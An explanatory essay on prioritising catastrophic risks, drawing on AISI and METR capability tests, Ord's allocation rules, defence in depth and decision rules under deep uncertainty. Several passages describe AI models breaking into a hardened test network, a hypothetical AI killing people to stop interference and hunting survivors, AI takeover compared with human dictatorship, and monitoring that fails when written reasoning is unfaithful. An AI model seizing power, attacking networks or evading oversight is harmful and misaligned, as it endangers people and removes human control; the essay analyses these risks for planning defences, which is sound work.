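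Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. That criticism largely doesn't apply to the 2024 model. His other objection, that governments may not choose the best policy, is harder to answer. Safety for the whole world benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. The model shows that a rich and well-governed world could become safe, but it doesn't show that ours will.

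*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, gives a different reply, which is that nobody should be confident that humanity won't survive for a very long time. If there is a 10% chance that the best case in the table is correct, its 160 centuries add 16 centuries to the expected value, even if the other 90% adds almost nothing. The post also suggests that the yearly extinction risk may be well below the 0.1% that some economists have assumed.

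Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission when applying his argument to AI, though such a body might also be one of the catastrophes on the list. His argument also doesn't imply that present dangers are unimportant. Preventing a pandemic that would kill 800 million people is very valuable even if humanity has only a few centuries left.

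### Three reasons for a changed estimate

An estimate can rise from 5% to 8% because the world has become more dangerous, because someone has learned more about a danger that hasn't changed, or because the method of calculation has changed. The assessor needs to know which of these happened, because a government might respond to a new threat with new defences, while a correction to the formula only requires a revised report.

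Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models for the British government, give a clear example of a change in the world. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and asked models to take control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Because the test was the same, the difference must come from the models.

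New evidence about existing conditions can change estimates as much as a change in the conditions themselves. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports its main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) At least one well-known forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration began before the report appeared, but outsiders couldn't see it clearly, partly because Anthropic had not released its newest models.

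The absence of a catastrophe is evidence too, though weak. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability of the lower figure rises to only 52%, and after five years to 62%.

Changes in an estimate that come from a new method are the easiest to mistake for changes in the risk itself. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although no model had become less capable (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Comparing an old figure for one model with a corrected figure for the next would therefore underestimate the progress between them.

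When a method changes, analysts should recalculate the old estimate with the new method before adding new data. METR (2026) refitted the long-run trend when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. That made later changes much easier to interpret.

A risk estimate often changes both because the risk has changed and because new evidence has revised the view of past progress. For example, AISI also estimates how fast models' time horizons are growing, meaning the length of the cyberattack tasks they complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, the first figure implies an eightfold increase and the second a 34-fold one. New models came out between the two estimates, and their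 results also changed the estimate of how fast progress had been since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

A model's name may not show which version testers measured. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

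### When the tests stop working

Measurements become less reliable just as the models become most worrying. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could calculate a horizon only by limiting how much text each model could process, because success rates without that limit were too high for the calculation to work.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The uncertainty was already large for less capable models. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but stressed that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 20 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7.

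A trend that levels off near the limit of a test may reflect the limits of the test more than those of AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But the models were much weaker at tasks that need judgement, a difference that a single trend line would hide. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

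### Why a capability trend is not a risk trend

Touzet and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks themselves. A test score belongs at the start of a risk model. The steps from the score to harm depend on who might misuse the system, their access to it, their targets and the defences they meet.

In the Zero Energy test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI, however, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to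 The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both can be right, because the test may understate what the models can do and still overstate what a criminal could do with them against an alert security team.

Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm from cyberattacks multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI doubles the chance of success and increases the number of attempts by half, while better backups cut the damage from each successful attack by 60%. Successful attacks would triple, but expected harm would rise by only 20%, rather than tripling as it would without the better backups.

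Risk can also rise faster than capability. The success rate at getting into Zero Energy rose from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successor, though the successor may have improved only moderately on other tests. If an important real target had similar defences, the risk to it would barely change for years and then increase suddenly.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate even capability, because real work is messier than test tasks. He cites data from inside OpenAI suggesting that the horizon for its actual research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to infer directly from a test horizon how much research AI can automate. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker who fails four times out of five can often try again.

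### Deciding when to revise

An assessor can revise an estimate when a particular test result comes in, on a fixed date, or when an assumption behind it changes. Each approach misses some changes that another would catch.

A *capability trigger* is a test result that requires a new assessment, such as the first time a model completes a certain kind of attack. It responds quickly to improvements in AI, but it can go out of date unnoticed if the test is too easy, because once every new model passes, the test can't detect further improvement. Zero Energy, for example, took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A capability trigger also doesn't respond when the danger grows for other reasons, such as a government dismissing half its security specialists.

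People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Six weeks before METR's investigation appeared, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Her judgement came from outside Anthropic, but such a disagreement is a sign that the existing rating needs another look.

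A *periodic risk report* is due on a fixed date whether or not anything seems to have happened, so it can pick up slow changes that set off no trigger, including changes in society. However, it can go out of date before the next one is due. If a quantity doubles every four months, a yearly report will understate it by a factor of eight just before the next report appears. The easiest sign that a report is out of date is that its evidence predates the latest models. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that AI progress "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the security company fromIT, summarises the advice as meaning that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

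A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can keep it current by attaching a measurable indicator to each claim and reopening the case when an indicator leaves its expected range. A case might claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help, that its safeguards block nearly all requests for such help, and that staff would detect the rest within an hour. The indicators would be test results, the rate at which testers get past the safeguards, and detection times. Zero Energy could have supported the first claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for GPT-6 Astra. A safety case is stale if nobody has measured an indicator since the system changed, or if a measurement contradicts a claim and the conclusion stays the same.

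Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases do not try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely harm is. They recommend basing them on a risk model and updating that model with test results, incidents and the findings of people who try to make the system misbehave.

When risks are linked, new information about one may require changes to the estimates for several. In the original version of the invented example, suppose the assessor learns that the probability of a race between developers is 75% rather than 50%. The probability of loss of control then rises from 10% to 13%, and the probability of a pandemic rises from 5% to 6.5%. If separate teams maintain these estimates and only the loss-of-control team learns about the change, the two estimates will assume different probabilities of a race.

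## Choosing which risk to reduce first

A government with up-to-date estimates of each risk still has to decide where to spend its next billion dollars, and the best choice depends on how much the money would reduce each one. The largest risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce. If a billion dollars would lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 2% risk by 1 point, spending it on the smaller risk does ten times as much good, provided the two outcomes are equally bad.

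The better guide to priority is *risk reduction*, or how much a measure lowers total risk or expected harm, relative to its cost. This depends on how large the risk is, how easy it is to reduce (its *tractability*), and how much others already spend on reducing it, because they will usually have taken the cheapest opportunities.

### Spending in proportion to the risk

Ord proposes that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total if all the risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview, he puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, with 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Under his rule, AI would get about 60% of the world's spending on existential risk and engineered pandemics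 about 20%. Natural pandemics, at 1 in 10,000, would get less than 0.1%.

This is an ideal for the whole world's spending. Ord advises a single donor to help bring actual spending closer to it, which could mean giving everything to one neglected risk.

Ord credits the rule to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In a critique of Ord's chapter on comparing risks, four readers traced it to an article in which Cotton-Barratt had stated it as a conjecture. Whether the rule holds depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

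Take the pandemic (A, 5%) and the loss of control (B, 10%) from the invented example, and ignore the small chance that both happen. Suppose each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of the original risk. The effect of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it. With $30 billion available, the best division, which matches Ord's rule, is $10 billion for A and $20 billion for B, because 5 ÷ 10 equals 10 ÷ 20, so moving a dollar either way gains nothing.

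Now suppose that every $10 billion spent on a risk halves the remaining risk. The best plan is to spend the first $10 billion on B, which brings it down to 5%, and then split the rest equally. Out of $90 billion, B would get $50 billion and A $40 billion, although B started out twice as large.

The critics mainly object that Ord treats tractability as essential to setting priorities but hardly tries to estimate it. They accept that he may have had good reasons, but they think some differences in tractability can be seen in advance. Scientists understand dangerous pathogens fairly well, and the remaining obstacles are mostly in engineering and policy. Nobody has a comparably precise account of how advanced AI would go wrong. If a billion dollars could remove either 1% of Ord's AI risk or 4% of his pandemic risk, it would reduce risk by 0.10 percentage points if spent on AI and 0.13 if spent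 on pandemics, so pandemics would come first even though their risk is a third as large.

The critics are right that it is better to try to find out how tractable a risk is than to rely on a rule for unknown tractability. But confusion about a problem doesn't make work on it worthless. A research programme with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing a fifth of the risk removes 2% of the risk on average.

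Ord also suggests giving extra attention to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. A risk is *soon* if it could strike in the next few years, too early for later generations to deal with it. It is *sudden* if it would unfold too quickly for people to respond once it began. It is *sharp* if no smaller disaster of the same kind is likely to come first and alarm people into acting.

The critics ask how to combine these considerations with probability. One person might put AI first because its risk is both sharp and the largest, while another might put nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave the world weaker against other dangers. Someone who already has a preference could pick whichever consideration supports it. Assessors can limit this by treating every consideration as evidence about how much spending now would lower the risk. For example, a sharp risk deserves more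 money today because no warning will prompt other people to spend later. An assessor who thinks this matters can estimate how much, and others can dispute the figure.

### How other risks change the benefit

The benefit of removing a risk also depends on the risks that remain. If A and B are independent, their total is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Without A, it is P(B). Removing A therefore lowers the total by

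P(A) × (1 − P(B))

or A's probability times the chance that B doesn't happen. Preventing A makes no difference to the total in futures where B happens anyway.

This matters most when the risks are large. Two independent risks of 90% give a total risk of 99%. Removing one lowers the total by 9 percentage points, to 90%, and then removing the other lowers it by 90 points, to zero. Either measure therefore reduces the total ten times as much if the other is already in place. A government that judged the measures separately might reject both, even though together they would eliminate both risks.

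People who are very pessimistic about AI therefore have a reason to value work on other risks less. Suppose a pandemic poses an independent 5% risk of extinction. Eliminating that risk lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, but by only 0.5 points for someone who puts it at 90%. In both cases the chance of survival rises by about a twentieth of its previous value, but the pessimist starts from a much smaller chance.

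Ord covers effects of this kind in an appendix to *The Precipice*. In a forum discussion of a paper he co-wrote on the subject, the philosopher Adam Elga agrees with Ord that they make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. In an example with an 80% chance of surviving one of two risks, Elga calculates that work on that risk would add about 24% more to overall survival than work on the other. He considers the difference modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. For instance, if A is 5% and B is 10%, removing A lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points instead of 5.

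If the risks are dependent, removing one lowers the total risk by the probability that it alone would have happened. When the race drives both risks, removing A lowers the total by 4.32 percentage points and removing B lowers it by 9.32. If A never happened without B, removing A would not lower the total.

Using expected loss can lead to a very different choice. In the earlier version where a pandemic makes loss of control more likely, the pandemic's own expected loss is 5 units, but removing the pandemic lowers the total expected loss by 8 units, from 38 to 30. The other 3 units come from losses of control that the pandemic would have helped to cause.

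### Working on a common driver

The total risk in the original invented example is 14.32%. The table compares three measures, using invented costs and the earlier weights of 100 units of harm for A and 300 for B.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Fall in total risk | Fall in expected loss | Cost | Fall in total risk per $1 billion | Fall in expected loss per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
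| Halve B, with or without a race | 4.66 points | 15 units | $20 billion | 0.23 points | 0.75 units |
| Halve A, with or without a race | 2.16 points | 2.5 units | $5 billion | 0.43 points | 0.50 units |
| Halve the chance of a race (R) | 4.20 points | 10.5 units | $10 billion | 0.42 points | 1.05 units |

B is the largest risk, and halving it does the most good if cost is ignored. Per dollar, reducing A lowers total risk the most, slightly more than reducing R does, but reducing R lowers expected loss the most. A ranking of only the catastrophes would leave out R.

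Ord's example of a driver that could outrank many of the catastrophes on a list is war between great powers. According to Wiblin and colleagues, he estimates that the possibility of such a war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century. That is more than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and volcanoes, though most wars between great powers would not themselves be existential catastrophes.

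The figures for R are based on the assumption that the race causes the extra danger. If racing is only a sign of a reckless industry, much of the recklessness would remain after an agreement stopped the race, and both risks would fall by less. Drivers such as international rivalry may also be much harder to change than laboratory security. A large calculated benefit is a reason to look for practical ways to reduce a driver, but there may not be any.

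The benefits in the table also can't be added together. Once the chance of a race has been halved, halving B lowers the total by 3.31 points instead of 4.66, because a race would have caused some of the losses of control that halving B prevents.

### Why working down a list can fail

An official who has scored every measure will usually fund the best one, then the next best, until the money runs out. This works when the measures cost the same and their benefits add up, but it can fail when the benefits overlap.

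Suppose there are four routes to a loss of control, that no two can happen together, and that their probabilities add up to 10%.

| Invented figures | The system runs in a large data centre | The system runs on scattered computers |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer releases it | 3% | 2% |
| Somebody steals it | 3% | 2% |

Three measures cost the same, and each works perfectly on the routes it covers:

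- Emergency switches in large data centres remove 6 points.
- Strict testing before release removes 5 points.
- Strong security against theft removes 5 points.

The government should buy the switches if it can fund only one measure, but if it can fund two, it should buy testing and security, which together remove all 10 points. Combining the switches with either of the others removes only 8, because the switches already remove 3 of the 5 points that testing or security would remove. No single priority list is right for both budgets, since the best single measure is not part of the best pair.

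The government has to compare whole sets of measures before it buys any. If it only rescored the remaining measures after each purchase, it would find that testing and security were now worth 2 points each, but it would already have bought the switches.

The same conflict arises when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated. Cox, in his 2009 article on hazard rankings, considered this common in practice. For example, suppose two ways of monitoring an AI system each have a 60% chance of working, but they succeed or fail together because both depend on the system's written reasoning being an accurate record of what it is doing. Using both still gives only a 60% chance that at least one works. Replacing one with an independent method that has a 50% chance of working raises this to 80%. Ranking the methods by their individual scores would still put the two similar ones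 first.

Cox argued that the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards and computer security ignore such correlations and so generally recommend worse choices than they could. He favoured the methods that investors use to choose a portfolio, in which the value of each asset depends on the others. For AI, the harder part is usually estimating how the measures overlap, since a computer can compare all 15,504 ways of choosing 5 measures out of 20 in moments. Where estimating all the overlaps is too much work, an official can draw up the list and then check whether swapping any funded measure for an unfunded one would help. In the example, swapping the switches for whichever of testing and security is missing raises the benefit from 8 points to 10.

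Cost can create another kind of overlap. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Martin and Pindyck consider measures so expensive that paying for one leaves society noticeably poorer. In their example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless somebody prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so it falls faster as people get poorer.

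| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe, and preventing each one costs 35%, so both measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best by preventing only one, because a second sacrifice hurts more once the first has reduced consumption.

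Martin and Pindyck also describe a case with three catastrophes, where preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society can prevent only one, the first is the best choice. Preventing all three is better than preventing only the first, but the best option overall is to prevent only the other two.

In their model, other dangers make each preventive measure more valuable, because survivors of one catastrophe are poorer and so have more to gain from avoiding another. The opposite is true of existential risks, because there may be nobody left to benefit from the measure. An assessor therefore has to know whether people could recover from a catastrophe before deciding how it affects the value of preventing others.

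The problem of cost arises when a measure is large relative to the whole economy, or when many smaller measures have a large combined effect. Better security at AI companies would not by itself make a country noticeably poorer, but a long worldwide halt to AI development might, if AI would otherwise have made people much richer.

### Prevention, response and resilience

After choosing a risk, a government still has to decide at what stage to fight it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops it from becoming global. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing long-term recovery.

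A risk leads to extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. With invented figures for an engineered pandemic, c might be 20%, g 30% and e 5%, which gives 0.3%.

Halving c, g or e halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the money available. Comparing cuts in percentage points is misleading. A five-point cut to c lowers p to 0.225%, and the same cut to g lowers it to 0.25%. A five-point cut to e would eliminate the risk, but it would be far harder because it would mean making extinction impossible.

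Suppose the first halving costs $10 billion for prevention, $15 billion for response and $25 billion for resilience, and that each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $10 billion should spend it all on prevention. With $70 billion, it could halve c three times, reducing p to about 0.04%, or halve c twice and g and e once each, reducing p to about 0.02%. Diminishing returns therefore favour spreading a large budget over all three layers, while a small one may do more good in a single layer.

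For some risks, work on one of the layers would achieve little. A large asteroid would probably cause a global disaster as soon as it struck, so g is close to 100% and money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Pandemics start small and spread, so an early response is valuable. If an outbreak doubles every four days, it is 32 times as large after twenty days. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the catastrophe must not disable the response to it, so a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on computers.

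The same reasoning suggests spending differently on sudden loss of control to AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. People might have very few opportunities to respond. Shelters would also protect people less well than in a pandemic, because a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could look for survivors and anticipate their plans. Both g and e would be high and hard to reduce, so most of the money would be best spent on prevention. A gradual loss of control would leave more time to respond, if people noticed it.

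Because the formula measures only extinction risk, it makes resilience look as useful as prevention. In the pandemic example, halving c also halves the chance of any pandemic starting, from 20% to 10%, while halving e saves lives only if a pandemic has already become global and would otherwise have killed everyone. A government that also cares about disasters short of extinction should give more priority to prevention.

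Some conditions weaken all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war that makes governments less able to cooperate against many dangers. A condition that raised c, g and e by half each would make extinction more than three times as likely, while a measure that lowered each by a fifth would nearly halve the risk.

One disaster can also remove the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at a different airport had forced many flights to divert. The resulting congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and taking off. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might similarly cause extinction when neither would have done so alone.

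Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not work out how to divide money between different risks, and their formula leaves out interactions between layers, though they recognise that these can matter. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment, but they might also hinder terrorists.

### Measures that raise another risk

Legal penalties are a common example of a measure with mixed effects. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect people to take fewer risks when others can hold them responsible for the consequences, but warn that blame also encourages them to hide dangers. A law that punished AI companies for accidents might therefore make accidents less frequent but harder to contain.

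Central control of AI poses a harder choice. One or more governments could put the most advanced AI under a single project and forbid anyone else to build it. With no rivals, the project could take as long as it needed to test its systems. It could refuse dangerous requests, and it would have fewer copies to protect from theft. This could reduce misuse, racing and loss of control at once.

The main argument against a national project is that whoever controlled it would have no rival able to resist them. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could do much of their work. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson, who studies sudden AI-enabled seizures of power, discussed how tiny groups could carry them out. A national project might also alarm other countries into starting their own, replacing a race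 between companies with one between states.

Supporters of a public project can reply that leaving AI to competing companies doesn't prevent a seizure of power either. The company that wins the race might attempt one, whereas courts and a legislature could oversee a public project. How much this oversight helps depends on whether those institutions could still restrain the people running the project once its AI systems were powerful.

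Suppose, with invented figures, that central control lowers the chance of permanently losing control to AI from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 1% to 4%. The two outcomes can't both happen, so their combined probability falls by one percentage point, from 11% to 10%. If they are equally bad, central control is slightly better. If a dictatorship is more than a third worse than losing control to AI, central control does more harm than good.

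The choice therefore depends on how human and AI takeovers compare, which Davidson tries to assess. Besides the arguments about kindness and ruthlessness above, he considers competence. An AI system able to seize the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely than a human ruler to make a disastrous mistake, for instance in dealing with threats. He thinks this matters a great deal, although a ruler who followed AI advice might do just as well.

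Davidson also considers a statistical argument on the other side. Most humans care about things like friendship and happiness, but the values of future AI systems are much less certain. The humans or AI systems that seize power are likely to have worse values than is typical for their group. If values vary more among AI systems than among humans, an AI that seizes power could have worse values than a human who does, even if AI values are better on average. Davidson gives two reasons to discount this argument. He expects AI to have goals that people would recognise, because humans and AI systems learn similar concepts from the same world. And a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, though they could still have given it fairly good values.

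He points out that his case against human rulers has a weakness too. People often behave badly to gain or keep power, and a ruler with a secure position and almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Security and wealth would not restrain someone who wanted revenge or valued cruelty for its own sake.

These arguments are too speculative to show that one outcome is a third worse than the other. A government may do better to change the plan so that the decision depends less on this comparison. Suppose several countries had to approve the project's major decisions. This might limit the chance of a dictatorship to 2%, but make the project slower and less effective, so that the chance of losing control fell only to 7%. The combined probability would then fall by two percentage points instead of one, and the plan would be worthwhile unless a dictatorship was more than three times as bad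 as losing control to AI.

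## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed or unstable

A government can sometimes change a plan so that its decision depends less on a disputed judgement. Often it can't, and has to choose between measures that each look best under a different credible model. Decision theorists call it *deep uncertainty* when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model for estimating them.

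Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. Measure X halves the chance of losing control of AI (B), and measure Y halves the chance of a pandemic (A). The probability of A is 5% in both of two models, but the probability of B is 10% in model 1 and 1% in model 2. The table omits the small chance that both catastrophes happen. A measure's *regret* is how much less it achieves than the better of the two would have.

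| Invented figures, in percentage points | Model 1 (A 5%, B 10%) | Model 2 (A 5%, B 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from X | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in risk from Y | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Risk remaining after X | 10 | 5.5 |
| Risk remaining after Y | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Regret from choosing X | 0 | 2 |
| Regret from choosing Y | 2.5 | 0 |

### Four rules for choosing

The *expected value* rule weights each model by its probability. If model 1 has a probability of p, X lowers the risk by 0.5 + 4.5p points on average, which is more than Y's 2.5 when p is above 44%. Savage (1972) gave the classic defence of using personal probabilities in this way in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates for consistency chooses as if maximising expected utility. To apply the rule here, the government only needs to judge whether p is above 44%,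 so officials whose estimates range from 60% to 90% can still agree on X. This responds to the usual objection that nobody has good evidence for p, so the calculation disguises a guess.

*Worst-case choice*, or minimax, selects the option whose worst result is least bad, and it needs no probabilities for the models. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is the classic systematic account of its use in statistics, though the rule is older. Judged by the risk that remains, X is better because it leaves at most 10%, while Y could leave 12.5%. The main objection is that the rule ignores everything except the worst model. A third measure that left 9.9% under both models would beat X, even though X is barely worse under model 1 and much better under model 2. In a preface written in 1971, Savage listed minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered ill-founded. Defenders reply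 that the rule suits people who have no basis for calling the dangerous model unlikely and who could not recover if it proved correct. That reply is reasonable for a permanent loss of control, but someone still has to exclude far-fetched models.

The rule of *smallest maximum regret* goes back to Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). X could fall at most 2 points short of the better choice and Y at most 2.5, so the rule favours X. However, this ranking can depend on an option that nobody takes. If the government could also choose a measure Z that would lower the risk by 3.5 points under model 2 and do nothing under model 1, X's largest regret would rise to 3, Y's would stay at 2.5 and Z's would be 5. The rule would then favour Y, although the government has learned nothing new about X or Y.

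A supporter of minimizing regret can answer that regret measures what a choice gives up, so it should depend on the other options available. Fixing the list of options before calculating regret would help. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists choosing the plan with the least regret, instead of the one with the most impact, as a mistake.

Officials can also use a *set of probabilities*, for example if they agree only that model 1 has a probability between 30% and 60%. Under the rule that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, they calculate each option's expected result under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected result is highest. At 60%, the expected remaining risk is 8.2% with X and 8.9% with Y, so they would choose X. The rule is the same as expected value if the set contains a single probability,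 and the same as worst-case choice if it contains every probability from 0% to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on preferences. One of them is aversion to uncertainty, which means that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The objection is that the rule uses only the pessimistic end of the range. Here, it selects X whenever the top of the range is above 44%, however low the bottom is, and officials may have no better grounds for the top of a range than for a single figure. The reply is that giving a rough range assumes less than giving an exact number, and that officials can check whether moving the ends of the range would change the choice.

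### Why two readings of "worst case" disagree

Two officials who both think they are being cautious could choose differently. One who wants the largest guaranteed reduction in risk would choose Y, which removes 2.5 points under either model, while X might remove only 0.5. The other would choose X if they wanted the lowest worst-case remaining risk.

They disagree because they use different worst cases. X reduces risk least under model 2, where the risk of losing control is already small, but the remaining risk is highest under model 1, where the risk of losing control is large. Seeking a guaranteed reduction therefore means planning for model 2, the safer world, because X would look like a waste of money there.

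The reduction is the original risk minus the remaining risk, and the original risk is 15% under model 1 but 6% under model 2. The original risk cancels out in expected value and regret, which compare X with Y within each model, but not in worst-case rules, which compare results from different models.

The remaining risk is the better measure for a government that cares about what happens to its citizens. An agency that has to show auditors what it achieved will find a guaranteed reduction more attractive, but choosing it may leave people less protected in the more dangerous scenario.

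### Testing measures against many models

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for long-term planning. Analysts using it test each measure against many models, without trying to settle which model is right. They look for the conditions under which the measure fails to meet an acceptable standard, and use what they find to improve the plan.

Say that the standard is a remaining risk of no more than 10%. The analysts try three values for A (2.5%, 5% and 10%) and four for B (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%), which makes twelve models. X and Y each meet the standard in six, but they fail under different conditions:

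- X fails whenever A is 10% or B is 20%.
- Y fails whenever B is 10% or more.

This suggests that a better plan is to fund X now and add Y if new evidence puts A near 10%. It meets the standard in nine of the twelve models and fails only when B is 20%. It costs more than either measure alone only if Y is added.

The main weakness of robust decision making is that the results depend on which models the analysts include. If they leave out the four models that put A at 10%, X passes in six of the remaining eight and Y in four. If they instead leave out the six models that put B at 10% or more, X passes in four of the remaining six and Y in all six. Counting models also gives each the same weight, which amounts to assigning probabilities that nobody has defended.

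Proponents can answer that the description of when a measure fails matters more than the count. X alone is not enough if A is 10%, whatever other models are on the list. Critics can also propose models of their own for the analysts to add. But analysts using this method will still miss a danger that every model omits.

### When neither measure is better

With a set of probabilities, the government could also decline to rank X and Y. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler with a stricter standard, under which one option ranks at least as high as another only if its expected result is at least as good under every probability in the set. If model 1's probability is between 30% and 60%, X's expected reduction ranges from 1.85 to 3.2 points. Y's is 2.5, so neither ranks above the other.

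This differs from a tie because a slight improvement to Y, say to 2.6 points, would break a tie but leaves this comparison unsettled. More evidence might settle it. If the range were 50% to 80%, X would be better at every probability in it.

An incomplete ranking accurately reflects what officials know, but it can lead to bad results over a series of decisions. Imagine that a government funds Y, moves the money to X after an election, and moves it back after the next one. Each move wastes enough money to lower the risk reduction by 0.1 points. The first move exchanges a reduction of 2.5 points for one of 4.9 or 0.4, depending on the model, which is permissible because neither option is better at every probability. The second move exchanges that for 2.3 points and is permissible for the same reason. The government ends up funding Y again, but with a reduction of 2.3 points instead of 2.5 under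 both models.

It could avoid this by keeping its current plan unless another is better at every probability. That rule can fail in a different way, as an example from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shows. Someone's probability for rain tomorrow covers the whole range from 10% to 80%, and a bookmaker offers them two bets in quick succession. They know in advance that both are coming:

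- The first wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Each bet looks good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others, so a person who judges them separately may refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a $5 profit, so a person who refuses both is worse off whatever the weather.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. He considers betting according to the middle of the range instead, here 45%. This avoids the loss, but the person then values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, so the range makes no difference to what they do.

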